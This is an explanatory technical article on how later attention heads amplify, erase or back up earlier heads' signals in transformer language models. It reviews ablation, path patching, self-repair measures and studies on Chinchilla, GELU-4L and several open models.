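# Backup, cleanup and amplification attention heads: the evidence that later heads refine what earlier heads write

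## How a later attention head can act on an earlier head's signal

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, the logit, for each possible next token. Its attention heads, which are arranged in layers, move information from one token to another. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has twelve layers of twelve heads.

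Attention heads in later layers often act on what heads in earlier layers have written. An amplification head adds more of an earlier head's signal. A cleanup head writes roughly the negative of an earlier head's output, erasing it. A backup head contributes little to a task while the heads that normally do it are working, but contributes more when a researcher removes them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reported the first examples of backup heads in GPT-2 small.

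These roles matter because they affect the results of ablation, the standard test of what a head does. Researchers overwrite the head's output with something uninformative and measure how much worse the model gets. An amplification head makes the ablated head look more important than its own output would justify, while cleanup and backup heads make it look less important. Telling cleanup from backup takes further measurement, and some of the terms below exist mainly for that purpose.

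### The residual stream and the two halves of a head

At every token position, a transformer keeps a vector, a list of several hundred to tens of thousands of numbers. The vector starts as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer reads it, computes something, and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. Attention heads write to it, and so do the MLP layers, which are blocks of simple neurons that work on one position at a time.

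The final vector in the residual stream is the starting vector plus the output of every component at that position, so a researcher can measure how much each component contributed. Because the stream is a sum, whatever a head writes stays in it until a later component adds its opposite.

Elhage and colleagues describe a head's work with two matrices. The QK (query-key) matrix determines where the head attends. The head uses it to compare the vector at the current position, the query, with the vectors at this and all earlier positions, the keys, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. The OV (output-value) matrix determines what the head writes, given where it attends. For example, in the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The QK matrices of some heads in GPT-2 small make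 them attend from the final "to" back to "Mary", and their OV matrices make them write a vector that raises the score of "Mary".

An earlier head's output can change what a later head writes by feeding into the later head's values, or change where it attends by feeding into its queries or keys. The effect through values is far simpler to calculate.

### The basic case: one direction, one later head

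Suppose a writer head has added a signal of size *s* along a direction *u* to the stream at the current position. A later head attends from this position to itself with weight *a*, between 0 and 1, and the rest of its attention goes to other positions. Real transformers also rescale the stream before each layer reads it (layer normalisation), but this example ignores that for now. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) observe in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* that a head attending from a position to itself just applies a fixed linear map to whatever is there. Let that map, the OV matrix, send *u* to *c* times *u*.

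The head then adds *a·c·s* along *u*, and the stream afterwards holds

(1 + *a·c*) · *s*.

Because the attention weight *a* is never negative, the sign of *c* determines whether the head amplifies or suppresses the signal, and *a* affects only how strongly it does so. When *a·c* = +0.5, the head increases the signal by half. When *a·c* = −0.8, it removes four fifths of the signal. At −1 it removes the signal entirely, and below −1 it reverses the signal's direction.

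Several heads can share the work of erasing a signal. Heads in the same layer read the same residual stream, so their effects add up, and four heads that each write −0.2 times the signal erase as much as one head that writes −0.8 times it. If those four were in successive layers, each would act only on what the previous ones had left, and about 41% of the signal would survive instead of 20%.

If *u* is an eigenvector of the OV matrix, *c* is its eigenvalue, which one can compute from the weights without running the model. Elhage and colleagues computed eigenvalues for the full map from input tokens to output scores in a small one-layer model, and counted 10 of its 12 heads as copying heads because their eigenvalues were mostly positive. They also warn against relying too heavily on this measure, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some token's own score. The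 signal a researcher cares about will rarely be an exact eigenvector, in which case *c* describes only the part of the output that lies along *u*, and the head writes in other directions too. The value of *a* also depends on the text, so even a head with a strongly negative *c* erases nothing if it never attends to the relevant position.

Elhage and colleagues suspected in 2021 that some heads and neurons clear space in the residual stream by reading what other layers wrote and writing its negative. They thought this might be needed because the stream is crowded. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of them have to communicate through it. The heads they pointed to attend mainly to the present token and have large negative OV eigenvalues, which is the basic case with *a* near 1 and *c* below zero.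 They called these observations hints. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) later measured such erasure in a four-layer model.

### Direct effect, total effect and the paths between them

At the end of the network, the model computes each token's logit as the dot product of the final vector and that token's stored vector, which is a row of the unembedding matrix. Since the final vector is a sum, the logit is a sum too, and each head's share is the dot product of its own output with the token's stored vector. Computing this share is called direct logit attribution. The model rescales the stream one last time before computing the logits, and to simplify the attribution, the researcher holds that scale fixed at its value in the intact run.

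The logit difference is often the more useful quantity. It is the score of the right token minus that of a chosen wrong one, "Mary" minus "John" in the example. Heads that raise every name's score equally don't change it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend it partly because it picks up components that push against the right answer, which a measure based on probability can miss. A cleanup head acting on a correct signal is one such component. However, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the difference also rises when an intervention only lowers the wrong token's score, and they advise checking the two scores separately.

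Direct logit attribution estimates a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the final logits without passing through later components. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the direct effect as the change in the logit when the head's output is replaced and every other component is held at its value from the intact run. The total effect is the change when later components are allowed to recompute, so it includes any response from later heads, which the direct effect excludes.

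A head's total effect can be smaller than its direct effect, even though removing a useful head may also disturb the components that depend on it. If a cleanup head normally erases most of an earlier head's signal, direct logit attribution still counts the whole signal as the earlier head's contribution and counts the erasure as a separate negative contribution from the cleanup head. The contributions add up correctly, but the earlier head's contribution alone overstates how much that head matters. Janiak and colleagues trace this error to the technique's unstated assumption that a direction written to the residual stream survives to the end.

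Path patching lets researchers ask more specific questions than either effect does. Wang and colleagues introduced it for the IOI task. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and replaces a head's output with its output from a different prompt, but only along chosen routes, such as from the writer head into the values of one particular later head. All other routes carry the original output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of routes by giving each component that reads an output its own copy of everything upstream. They also related it to the path-specific effect that computer scientist Judea Pearl defined for causal models.

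If removing head A lowers the right answer's score, A may affect the output only through a later head B, or A may affect the output directly while B reads A's signal and boosts or cancels it. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching paths can distinguish these two arrangements, but patching whole components cannot. B is an amplification or cleanup head, in the sense used here, only in the second arrangement.

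Studies differ in what they count as a "direct" effect, which makes their figures hard to compare. Wang and colleagues count paths through MLP layers as direct, but not paths through other attention heads. McGrath and colleagues exclude both.

### What replaces the ablated output

Total effects depend on what the researcher puts in place of the missing output. There are three common choices:

- Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros.
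- Mean ablation replaces it with its average over some set of prompts.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the value it takes on another prompt.

Setting a head's output to zero is the simplest way to ablate it and probably the worst. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant background, so zeroing it removes more than the information of interest. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, and instead used the head's mean output over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This preserves the information that the head is writing a name but removes which name it is. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses zero ablation for its main experiments, but includes a rerun under mean ablation because there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model.

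Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that an ablation can hurt by deletion, when it removes information that later components need, or by spoofing, when the replacement inserts false information and the model treats the prompt as a different one or as something unlike anything it met in training. To separate the two, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. On the IOI task, for the median attention head or MLP block, this constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. None of these replacements carries any information about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute all the excess damage to spoofing. A later head that changes its behaviour after an ablation may therefore be reacting to a strange input as much as to a missing signal.

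Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place zero, mean and resample ablation on a single scale. At +1 the component carries its normal signal, at 0 it carries nothing that favours either answer, and at −1 it carries the signal for the opposite answer. Zero and mean ablation fall at a different point for each prompt, depending on the data. Resample ablation should fall at the donor prompt's position.

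### Self-repair, with three later heads compared

The gap between direct and total effect now has a natural measure. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect.

If nothing downstream responds, the two changes are equal and self-repair is zero. In the paper's example, a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

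In this example, a writer head adds +2 to the right answer. Ablating the head brings that contribution to zero, so its direct effect changes by −2. One later head follows the writer head, and the kind of later head differs in each case.

An amplification head with *a·c* = +0.5 adds +1 to the logit in the intact model. Removing the writer removes both its direct contribution of 2 and this added 1, so the logit falls by 3. A cleanup head with *a·c* = −0.8 adds −1.6 in the intact model, which leaves a net contribution of 0.4. Removing the writer lowers the logit by only 0.4, because the cleanup head's −1.6 disappears too. A backup head adds nothing while the writer is present and +1.5 when it is absent, so removing the writer lowers the logit by 0.5.

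| Later head | Adds with writer present | Adds with writer removed | Change in the logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | +1 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Cleanup | −1.6 | 0 | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| Backup | 0 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

The negative figure for the amplification head reflects what Rushing and Nanda would call downstream breakage, rather than repair. The ablation makes a later component do worse.

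The cleanup and backup rows are hard to tell apart. Ablating the writer lowers the output by 0.4 with the cleanup head and 0.5 with the backup head, and self-repair is 1.6 and 1.5. On a real model, noise from prompt to prompt would hide these differences, even though the two models work quite differently. The cleanup head had already removed most of the writer's signal before the ablation, and the ablated model contributes nothing towards the right answer. The model with the backup head made full use of the writer's signal when intact, and after the ablation it makes up for most of the lost signal by another route.

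The formula cannot separate the two cases because, in this example, it measures only the change in the later head's contribution, after the ablation minus before. Going from −1.6 to 0 and going from 0 to +1.5 are nearly equal changes. McGrath and colleagues make the same point with a simpler model, in which the output is a signal plus a later component's response to it. If the response is always the exact negative of the signal, the output stays at zero. If the response is zero while the signal is intact and fully replaces the signal when it is ablated, the output stays at its full value. In both cases, ablating the signal has a total effect of zero.

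The later head's contribution in the intact model distinguishes cleanup from backup. Before the ablation, the cleanup head was pushing against the right answer and the backup head was doing nothing. Direct logit attribution on an ordinary run measures this contribution with very little extra computation. A negative contribution alone does not prove that a head is cleaning up after the writer, since, as Rushing and Nanda note, a third component further upstream could be driving both heads in opposite directions. Path patching from the writer to the later head can test for the link. A head may also combine cleanup and backup. If its contribution goes from −0.4 to +1.2, it shows self-repair of 1.6, of which a quarter is opposition that stopped and the rest is new support. The rescaling set aside earlier can also produce some self-repair without any later head, because removing an output tends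 to shrink the residual stream, and the model then scales up everything that is left.

The contribution *after* the ablation is a less reliable guide, because it depends on the replacement. If we measure the example by logit difference and use resample ablation with a donor prompt whose answer is the other name, the writer now contributes −2. The same cleanup head still multiplies by −0.8, so it now adds +1.6 in favour of the right answer. A researcher who looks only at the ablated run would mistake it for a backup head.

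Measuring the intact model may not be enough to find backup heads, although this limit does not apply to classifying them. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant head on every measure of that head in the intact model: its activation, the output's sensitivity to it, and the effect of ablating it alone. In the worked example, the backup contributes 0 in the intact model, as does any head that has nothing to do with the task. Finding out which of those heads would step in requires removing the writer.

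## Attention patterns and output attribution: the case for amplification heads

The term "amplification head" comes from *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), in which Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tested whether methods developed on small models still work on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Near the end of the network they found a group of heads that attend mostly to the last few tokens of the prompt, and they guessed that these heads strengthen an answer that earlier heads have already written. They based this guess on where the heads sit and what they attend to. They did not test it, which would require removing an earlier head and checking whether the later ones then contribute less.

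### Choosing the letter of a known answer

Lieberum and colleagues used multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Each prompt gives a question and four answers labelled A to D, and ends with "Answer: (", so that the next token should be a letter. The model has to identify the correct answer and then find its letter. The study deals only with the second step, which is hard for smaller models. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 32% when judged by the text of the answers, but only 26%, about chance, when it had to give the letter. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% by letter.

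Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and an MLP, for a total of 5,200 components. To find the ones that write the answer, Lieberum and colleagues applied direct logit attribution at the final token. They scored each component by its contribution to the correct letter's logit minus its average contribution to the logits of all four letters, so a component that raises every letter equally scores zero. They averaged the scores over 128 prompts from six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla does particularly well. Only 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the total positive direct effect.

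The study selected only the 45 components with the largest positive effects, so it could not find a head that erases the correct letter's signal. It could still find a head that lowers the three wrong letters, because the subtraction makes that look the same as raising the correct one.

Lieberum and colleagues then patched all 45 components at once. They ran the model on one prompt but replaced these components' outputs with those from a second prompt that had a different correct letter. The patched model recovered most of its usual accuracy on the second prompt's answer, so together the 45 components carry the answer to the output. But because the patch set every component's output directly, a head that depends on the others would have done as well as one that works independently. The experiment therefore did not test whether any of them amplify the rest.

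### Direct and total effects disagree

Patching the components one at a time gave less clear results. Total effects tracked direct effects only loosely, and the two components with the largest direct effects had clearly smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation. They suggested that later parts of the model might weaken scores that have grown too strong, a form of cleanup, but they did not investigate this. The gap could also come from the method, either because patching mixes activations from two prompts or because the direct-effect calculation holds the final scale fixed. They also suspected that backup behaviour was distorting some of the single-component results.

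Amplification makes a component's total effect larger than its direct effect, as in the worked example earlier, but for these two components the total effect is smaller. Amplification heads may still have acted on them and been outweighed by something else, but the measurements provide no evidence of this.

One head, L24H18, had a total effect far above its direct effect, but path patching pointed to a different mechanism. L24H18 reads the text of the correct answer and changes where certain later heads attend, and those heads then raise the correct letter's score. Lieberum and colleagues call such heads content gatherers.

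Lieberum and colleagues considered using total effects to exclude components whose direct effects later components cancel. But the total effects varied widely over 1,024 prompts, and almost all 45 components had a negative total effect whenever the correct letter was B. They could not explain this and kept all 45.

### Sorting the heads by value-weighted attention

To work out what the 32 heads do, Lieberum and colleagues looked at where each one attends. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, a measure known as value-weighted attention, because attention weights alone can be misleading. A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors, one from each position it attends to, and some of these vectors are much longer than others. Even a weight of 0.9 adds almost nothing if the vector is close to zero.

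Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) had already shown how much this correction can matter in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They studied BERT, an earlier Google language model whose heads attend heavily to commas, full stops and the special tokens that separate passages. These positions contributed little to the output. For the separator tokens, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so higher attention tended to go with shorter vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues took this as support for an earlier proposal that a head attends to separators when it has nothing to add.

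The two measures differ slightly. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of each vector after the head's output matrix had transformed it into the form that reaches the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues measured the length before that step, so their version can overstate the contribution of a position whose value the output matrix mostly discards.

They found that Chinchilla's heads fell roughly into four groups:

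- Correct letter heads attend to the letter of the correct answer.
- Uniform heads spread their attention about evenly over the four letters.
- Single letter heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever answer is correct.
- Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens of the prompt.

Lieberum and colleagues say that the boundaries between these groups are not sharp, and they put a few heads in a miscellaneous group. They chose the name "amplification" because the heads come late in the network and have this attention pattern. They hypothesize that the heads might do two different jobs, amplifying information already in the residual stream and collecting information from the last few tokens into the final one. On the link between the groups, they say only that they believe the correct letter heads act partly through the amplification heads.

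In an even more tentative appendix to the study, Lieberum and colleagues looked for heads that influence where the correct letter heads attend. Of the six strongest, three attend to the text of the correct answer. The other three attend mostly to the last two tokens and resemble the amplification heads. They speculate that these three are "cleaning up or amplifying a signal" that the first three wrote. The attention pattern fits either description, since whether a head adds or subtracts depends on its OV matrix. Path patching showed that the outputs of these heads increased attention to the correct letter, so they were not erasing the useful part of the signal, and anything they cleaned up was probably noise.

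A later survey, *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024), lists "Amplification Head" as an established type, without the earlier caution, and describes its output as amplified attention on the correct tokens. This description does not match the Chinchilla heads, which attend to the end of the prompt and not to the correct letter.

### What late attention to the last tokens can mean

A late head that attends to the final tokens could be amplifying the answer signal by reading it at the final position and adding more of it. It could also be gathering information from neighbouring tokens that was missing at the final position, or it could be doing almost nothing.

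*SinkRouter* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a head can attend strongly to a token and write almost nothing. In Llama-3.1-8B and several similar models, the special token at the start of the text attracts a large share of attention, but its value vector stays close to zero in every layer. If a head gives this token all but a fraction δ of its attention, the weighted sum of values is no longer than the token's value vector plus δ times the longest other value vector. To speed up text generation, Liu and colleagues detected groups of heads in this state, skipped their computation and used zero as their output. The models' accuracy remained competitive.

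Value-weighted attention immediately identifies nearly idle heads, so it can rule out the possibility that an amplification head is one of them. In Chinchilla, the direct effects had already ruled this out, since every amplification head was among the 45 main contributors.

Value-weighting does not rule out gathering, because a gathering head would read neighbouring tokens with long value vectors. In Chinchilla's prompts, the tokens of "Answer: (" all come after the four options, so each could already hold some information about the answer, and a late head could pool it.

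Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, found a clear case of gathering in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They showed it a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside the star. The model identifies the right panel at the word "star" but has to produce the answer at a later colon. Sixteen heads at the colon fetch the panel's location. To find the source, the researchers replaced the values these heads read, one token at a time, with values from a run on a different image and question. Replacing the values at the shape word switched the answer to the other run's panel in 47.3% of cases. Doing the same at the question mark that follows switched 9.9% of answers, and no other token switched more than 0.2%. When the researchers stopped these heads from reading any of the text, the model kept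 its original answer in only 7.8% of cases.

Patching one token at a time in this way could distinguish amplification from gathering in Chinchilla too. If an amplification head gets its signal from the final position, replacing the values at the neighbouring tokens should make little difference.

A head's attention pattern shows which token it reads, but not what information it gets there. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studies multiple-choice questions that models answer correctly until the prompt includes a persuasive passage for a wrong answer. In four families of open models, it traces the switch to a few heads that act at the final token. These look much like Chinchilla's correct letter heads, but they attend mainly to the line break at the end of each option instead of to its letter. The line break carries a representation of which option it belongs to, and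 the head copies it. For the main head in Llama-3, restoring only the attention pattern from a run without the persuasive passage raised the correct option's probability by 42 percentage points on average, while restoring the head's whole output raised it by 47.

Sun and colleagues warn that "superficially similar" final-token heads in a multiple-choice circuit can perform different operations. The amplification label is especially likely to obscure such differences. In this circuit, a line break that looked like mere formatting held the information that decided the answer.

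Attention to formatting doesn't show whether a head helps or hinders. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three small Pythia models four worked examples of a hidden rule and asked them to apply it to a new case. Wang sorted the heads into those that supported the right answer and those that opposed it. The opposing heads gave 15–29% of their attention to the commas and spaces that format the prompt, compared with 4–17% for the supporting heads. Removing the opposing heads improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

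Wang also measured how much each position contributed along the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one. In 20 of 27 cases, most of an opposing head's contribution came from the examples and the new question, despite the extra attention to formatting. Value-weighted attention cannot show this because it measures only a vector's length, and a long vector may point in a direction unrelated to the answer. A head's role could also change with the task. One group of heads opposed the right answer on a rule task but supported it when the task was to give antonyms.

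### Answers that grow through the late layers

If late heads amplify an answer, its score should keep rising after the model has selected it. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) observed this in open models in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, they replaced the residual stream at the final token with its value from a prompt that had a different correct letter. This switched the answer at layer 24 but not at earlier layers, and they traced the effect mainly to one head in layer 24. Attention heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 then widened the gap between the right letter and the others. In any one layer, only one to four of the 32 heads had a noticeable effect on the letters' scores. The MLPs raised the scores of all four letters together and did little to separate them.

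Amplification would produce this growth, but so would at least two other mechanisms. The later heads might retrieve the letter directly from the prompt, using the result of layer 24 only to determine where they attend. Or, as Wiegreffe and colleagues themselves suggest, the model may need a few more layers to convert the stored answer into a form that raises the letter's score. The signal could then seem to grow when projected onto the vocabulary only because it was becoming readable.

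The patching results show that the later layers follow whatever answer they receive, but Wiegreffe and colleagues did not measure how much each later head's own contribution changed when they removed the head that selected the answer.

### Removing the writer

Researchers could test whether a late head depends on an earlier one by ablating the earlier head, letting everything after it recompute, and measuring the late head's direct effect again. As in the worked example, an amplification head should then contribute less, a backup head more, and an independent head about the same. Researchers can also measure amplification by varying the strength of the earlier signal, in which case components whose contributions grow with it are called relays.

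If a later head amplifies an earlier head's output, its contribution must fall when the earlier head is ablated, but a fall alone doesn't establish amplification. For example, Chinchilla's correct letter heads rely on L24H18 to find the right letter, so removing L24H18 would probably reduce their contributions. But they copy the letter from elsewhere in the prompt rather than amplifying L24H18's signal, and L24H18 affects only where they attend. To rule this out, a researcher can hold the later head's attention pattern fixed, so that the ablation affects it only through the values it reads. A head that gathers information from other tokens may also contribute less if the earlier head acted at a neighbouring token, so the ablation should remove the earlier head's output only at the final position.

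With both restrictions in place, the possibilities separate as follows:

| What the late head does | Value-weighted attention | Contribution after the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifies a signal at the final token | High at the final token | Falls |
| Gathers from neighbouring tokens | High at those tokens | Stays about the same |
| Copies a letter that the writer helped it find | High at the letter | Stays about the same |
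| Attends but is nearly idle | Low everywhere | Near zero before and after |

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, ran the basic form of this test in three models, removing one earlier head in each. Most of the later heads tested then contributed less to the output: five of six in the first model, three of five in the second and two of three in the third. Where Frank reports their attention patterns, these amplifiers attended mainly to formatting and position tokens, which is broadly the pattern that led to the name "amplification heads" in Chinchilla.

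These results are better evidence for amplification than attention patterns are, because they show that later heads depend on an earlier one. They do not show whether the earlier head acts through the later heads' attention, the values they read, or both, since both were free to change.

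## Tracking whether a written signal survives in the undamaged model

Researchers can look for cleanup without ablating anything. An earlier head's output stays in the residual stream for some layers, then disappears because later heads add its negative. Researchers need to intervene only afterwards, to check that the later heads were responding to the earlier one.

### Following one head through GELU-4L

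Janiak and colleagues used this approach on GELU-4L, a four-layer research model with eight heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Neel Nanda had trained the model on 22 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% Python code. Janiak and colleagues released a first version of their work in 2023 and published it at a workshop in November 2024.

They define erasure in three steps. A component writes its output, later components read and use it, and then an erasing component reads it and writes the negative. Their experiments cover the first and third steps, but they did not identify which components use the output in between.

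To follow an output through the model, they used a measure called the projection ratio. For a state of the residual stream **a** and a head's output **b**, it is

projection ratio = (**a** · **b**) / ‖**b**‖².

This ratio is the share of **b** present in **a**. Suppose a head writes (2, 0) in a two-dimensional stream, and some layers later the stream holds (0.5, 3). The ratio is 1/4, so a quarter of what the head wrote is left, regardless of what other components have added in the second dimension. A ratio of 1 means that the head's full output remains, and a negative ratio means that the stream's component along **b** now points the opposite way.

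Janiak and colleagues computed the ratio for every component and every later state of the stream, on 300 random samples of the training data. The clearest case was L0H2, a head in the first layer (layers and heads are numbered from zero). Its ratio was about 0 before the head wrote anything and about 1 just afterwards. It stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2 wrote their outputs.

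The heads removing L0H2's output therefore had to be among the eight in layer 2. To find them, the researchers projected each later component's output onto L0H2's output. (Their description of this step swaps **a** and **b**, but the percentages they report only make sense if **b** is still L0H2's output.) Six heads, L2H2 to L2H7, had consistently negative ratios. The median ratio for the sum of their outputs was −0.907, so together they typically removed about 91% of what L0H2 had written. The middle half of the values ran from −1.128 to −0.700. A ratio of −1 would be exact cancellation, so in at least a quarter of cases the six heads wrote more than enough to cancel L0H2's output.

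A negative projection could still be a coincidence if the layer-2 heads were responding to something else, such as the token's position in the text, and happened to write against L0H2's direction. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the vectors that the erasing heads use to compute their values, but left the heads' queries and keys unchanged. The heads' attention patterns stayed the same, but they no longer copied L0H2's output. The ratio after layer 2's attention rose from 0.12 to 0.91, and the median ratios of the individual heads moved close to zero. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on L0H2's output reaching the heads' values.

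This is good evidence for cleanup because the later heads oppose the writer in the intact model and stop doing so when its signal is missing from their values. The experiment also kept their attention fixed, a control that Frank's test of amplification lacked.

With the path cut, the ratio still fell in the layers after layer 2, which suggests that later components also erase L0H2's output. It is hard to tell whether they normally erase much, since the layer-2 heads usually leave only 12% of it. A low ratio also shows only that one direction has been emptied, and another component may already have copied the information to a different direction. Nobody has shown that the model reuses the emptied direction, as Elhage and colleagues had in mind when they suggested that some heads free up space. Janiak and colleagues stress that they studied one head in one model.

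### An effect that direct logit attribution credits and later heads erase

Direct logit attribution scores a head's output as if all of it reached the end of the network. Most of L0H2's output doesn't, so its scores should be misleading, and Janiak and colleagues built prompts to show this. They chose four tokens whose unembedding vectors point in the same direction as L0H2's output: "bottom", "State", "Church" and the double underscore common in Python names. They then wrote a prompt for each token that makes it the model's top prediction.

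One of the prompts is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". GELU-4L predicts "bottom", with "top" second, 1.07 logits behind. Direct logit attribution attributes a sizeable share of that gap to L0H2. Taken at face value, the score means that a head in the first layer helps the model work out that the missing word is the opposite of "top".

If L0H2 were doing this, it would need information from the prompt. Janiak and colleagues therefore gave it input from 300 unrelated texts of the same length and recomputed its score. The score barely changed, so L0H2 seemed to favour "bottom" over "top" about as strongly when its input had nothing to do with cupboards. The other three prompts, such as "I went to university at Michigan" (predicted next word "State"), gave the same result. For comparison, they ran the test on four other heads, chosen because they had the highest scores on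 the respective prompts, and those heads' scores changed drastically.

To see how much of L0H2's apparent contribution later heads cancel, the researchers took the model's two most likely next tokens at every position in 30 training samples and computed L0H2's contribution to the gap between them. They did the same for the erasing heads, counting only the part of those heads' output that came from reading L0H2. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.61.

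At that rate, if attribution gave L0H2 a score of +1.0 towards "bottom", the six erasing heads would cancel 0.61 of it. The full list would show a positive score for L0H2 and negative scores for several later heads. A researcher could easily mistake those later heads for negative heads that suppress "bottom" whatever its source, when they are only removing part of what L0H2 wrote.

The slope of 0.61 is lower than the 91% in the previous experiment, but the 91% covers all of L0H2's output, while the slope covers only the part that separates two particular tokens. The slope also describes a line through widely scattered points.

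Swapping the input in the cupboard example shows that L0H2's score has nothing to do with the prompt's meaning, but not that its contribution is erased. A head that always slightly favoured "bottom" would give the same result, and its contribution could still reach the output. The evidence for erasure comes from the 300 samples and from cutting the path. Janiak and colleagues did not report what the erasing heads did on the cupboard prompt.

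They recommend using prompts with different correct answers, because a fixed bias like L0H2's helps on some prompts and hurts on others, so it tends to average out. They also recommend patching alongside attribution to detect indirect effects.

To measure how common this kind of cancellation is, Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up contributions for and against the predicted token in 18 models, treating each neuron and each channel of each attention head as a separate component. The contributions against the token totalled a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. Not all of this is cleanup, because most of these components may never have read the ones they cancel, and counting such small components separately includes opposing contributions that would cancel out within a whole head. Oskin also measured how well a written direction survives in a model with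 GPT-2 small's architecture. A vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the end of the network, while one written in the last third kept up to eight tenths. Direct logit attribution is therefore much riskier for an early head like L0H2 than for the late heads that Lieberum and colleagues studied in Chinchilla.

### Adjacent layers that partly reverse each other

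Erasure may extend far beyond one head in a small model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, looked for it between whole layers in seven families of open models. For each token, they compared the total that a layer's attention and MLP add to the residual stream with the total that every other layer adds.

The comparison used cosine similarity, which measures the vectors' direction and ignores their length. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. If layers only added new information or reinforced old information, the values should be around zero or above.

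Over about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 in five of the seven model families: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. Typical values ranged from −0.3 to −0.15, and the lowest were about −0.4. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of each model. For layers further apart, the average similarity was not negative. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

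A cosine of −0.2 indicates a much weaker effect than the one in GELU-4L. If two adjacent layers write vectors of equal length, the second removes a fifth of what the first wrote, whereas the six heads in GELU-4L removed about nine tenths. The reversal also accounts for only 4% of the second vector's squared length, and the rest lies in other directions.

Still, −0.2 is far from what chance would produce. Patrawala and colleagues compared it with two null models, both of which assume that adjacent layers write independently of each other:

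- In the first, both outputs are random vectors with no preferred direction. In *d* dimensions, their cosine similarity averages 0 with a variance of 1/*d*. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and a value of −0.1 is already six standard deviations below the mean.
- The second uses the layers' real outputs, but pairs one layer's output on one token with the next layer's output on a different token. The average was −0.004 and the standard deviation 0.033, so −0.1 is about three standard deviations below the mean.

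The second comparison, which shuffles the tokens, is more demanding because real outputs do not spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. In the layers where the effect is strongest, 500 to 800 dimensions hold 80% of the variation, which makes large chance similarities more likely. Shuffling also tests whether each layer simply adds a constant vector that opposes its neighbour's. If that were the case, shuffling would make no difference, but it removed nearly all of the opposition, so the opposition depends on the particular token.

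The similarities form two clusters, a large one near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1, so the average does not come from a few extreme cases. Patrawala and colleagues count a pair of adjacent layers as a correction if its similarity is below −0.1, the low point between the clusters.

Some tokens get many more corrections than others. In text generated by Llama 3.1 8B, line breaks averaged 12.4 corrections and the word "sustainability" averaged 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation generally had more corrections than ordinary English words, and the special token at the start of the text had none. The number of corrections per token also rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of context. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that tokens need more correction when their meaning depends more on what came before.

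### Where the pattern comes from

The opposition between neighbouring layers develops during pretraining, so it can't be a product of the later fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. Patrawala and colleagues measured it at seven published checkpoints from the training of OLMo 7B. They found no consistent opposition at 5% of training. By 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, it had appeared in the middle of the network, and it then grew stronger and spread to more layers. Two OLMo 2 models developed it in the same way.

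Its absence from GPT-2 and Phi is unexplained. Patrawala and colleagues point out that both use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but they did not train the same model with and without dropout.

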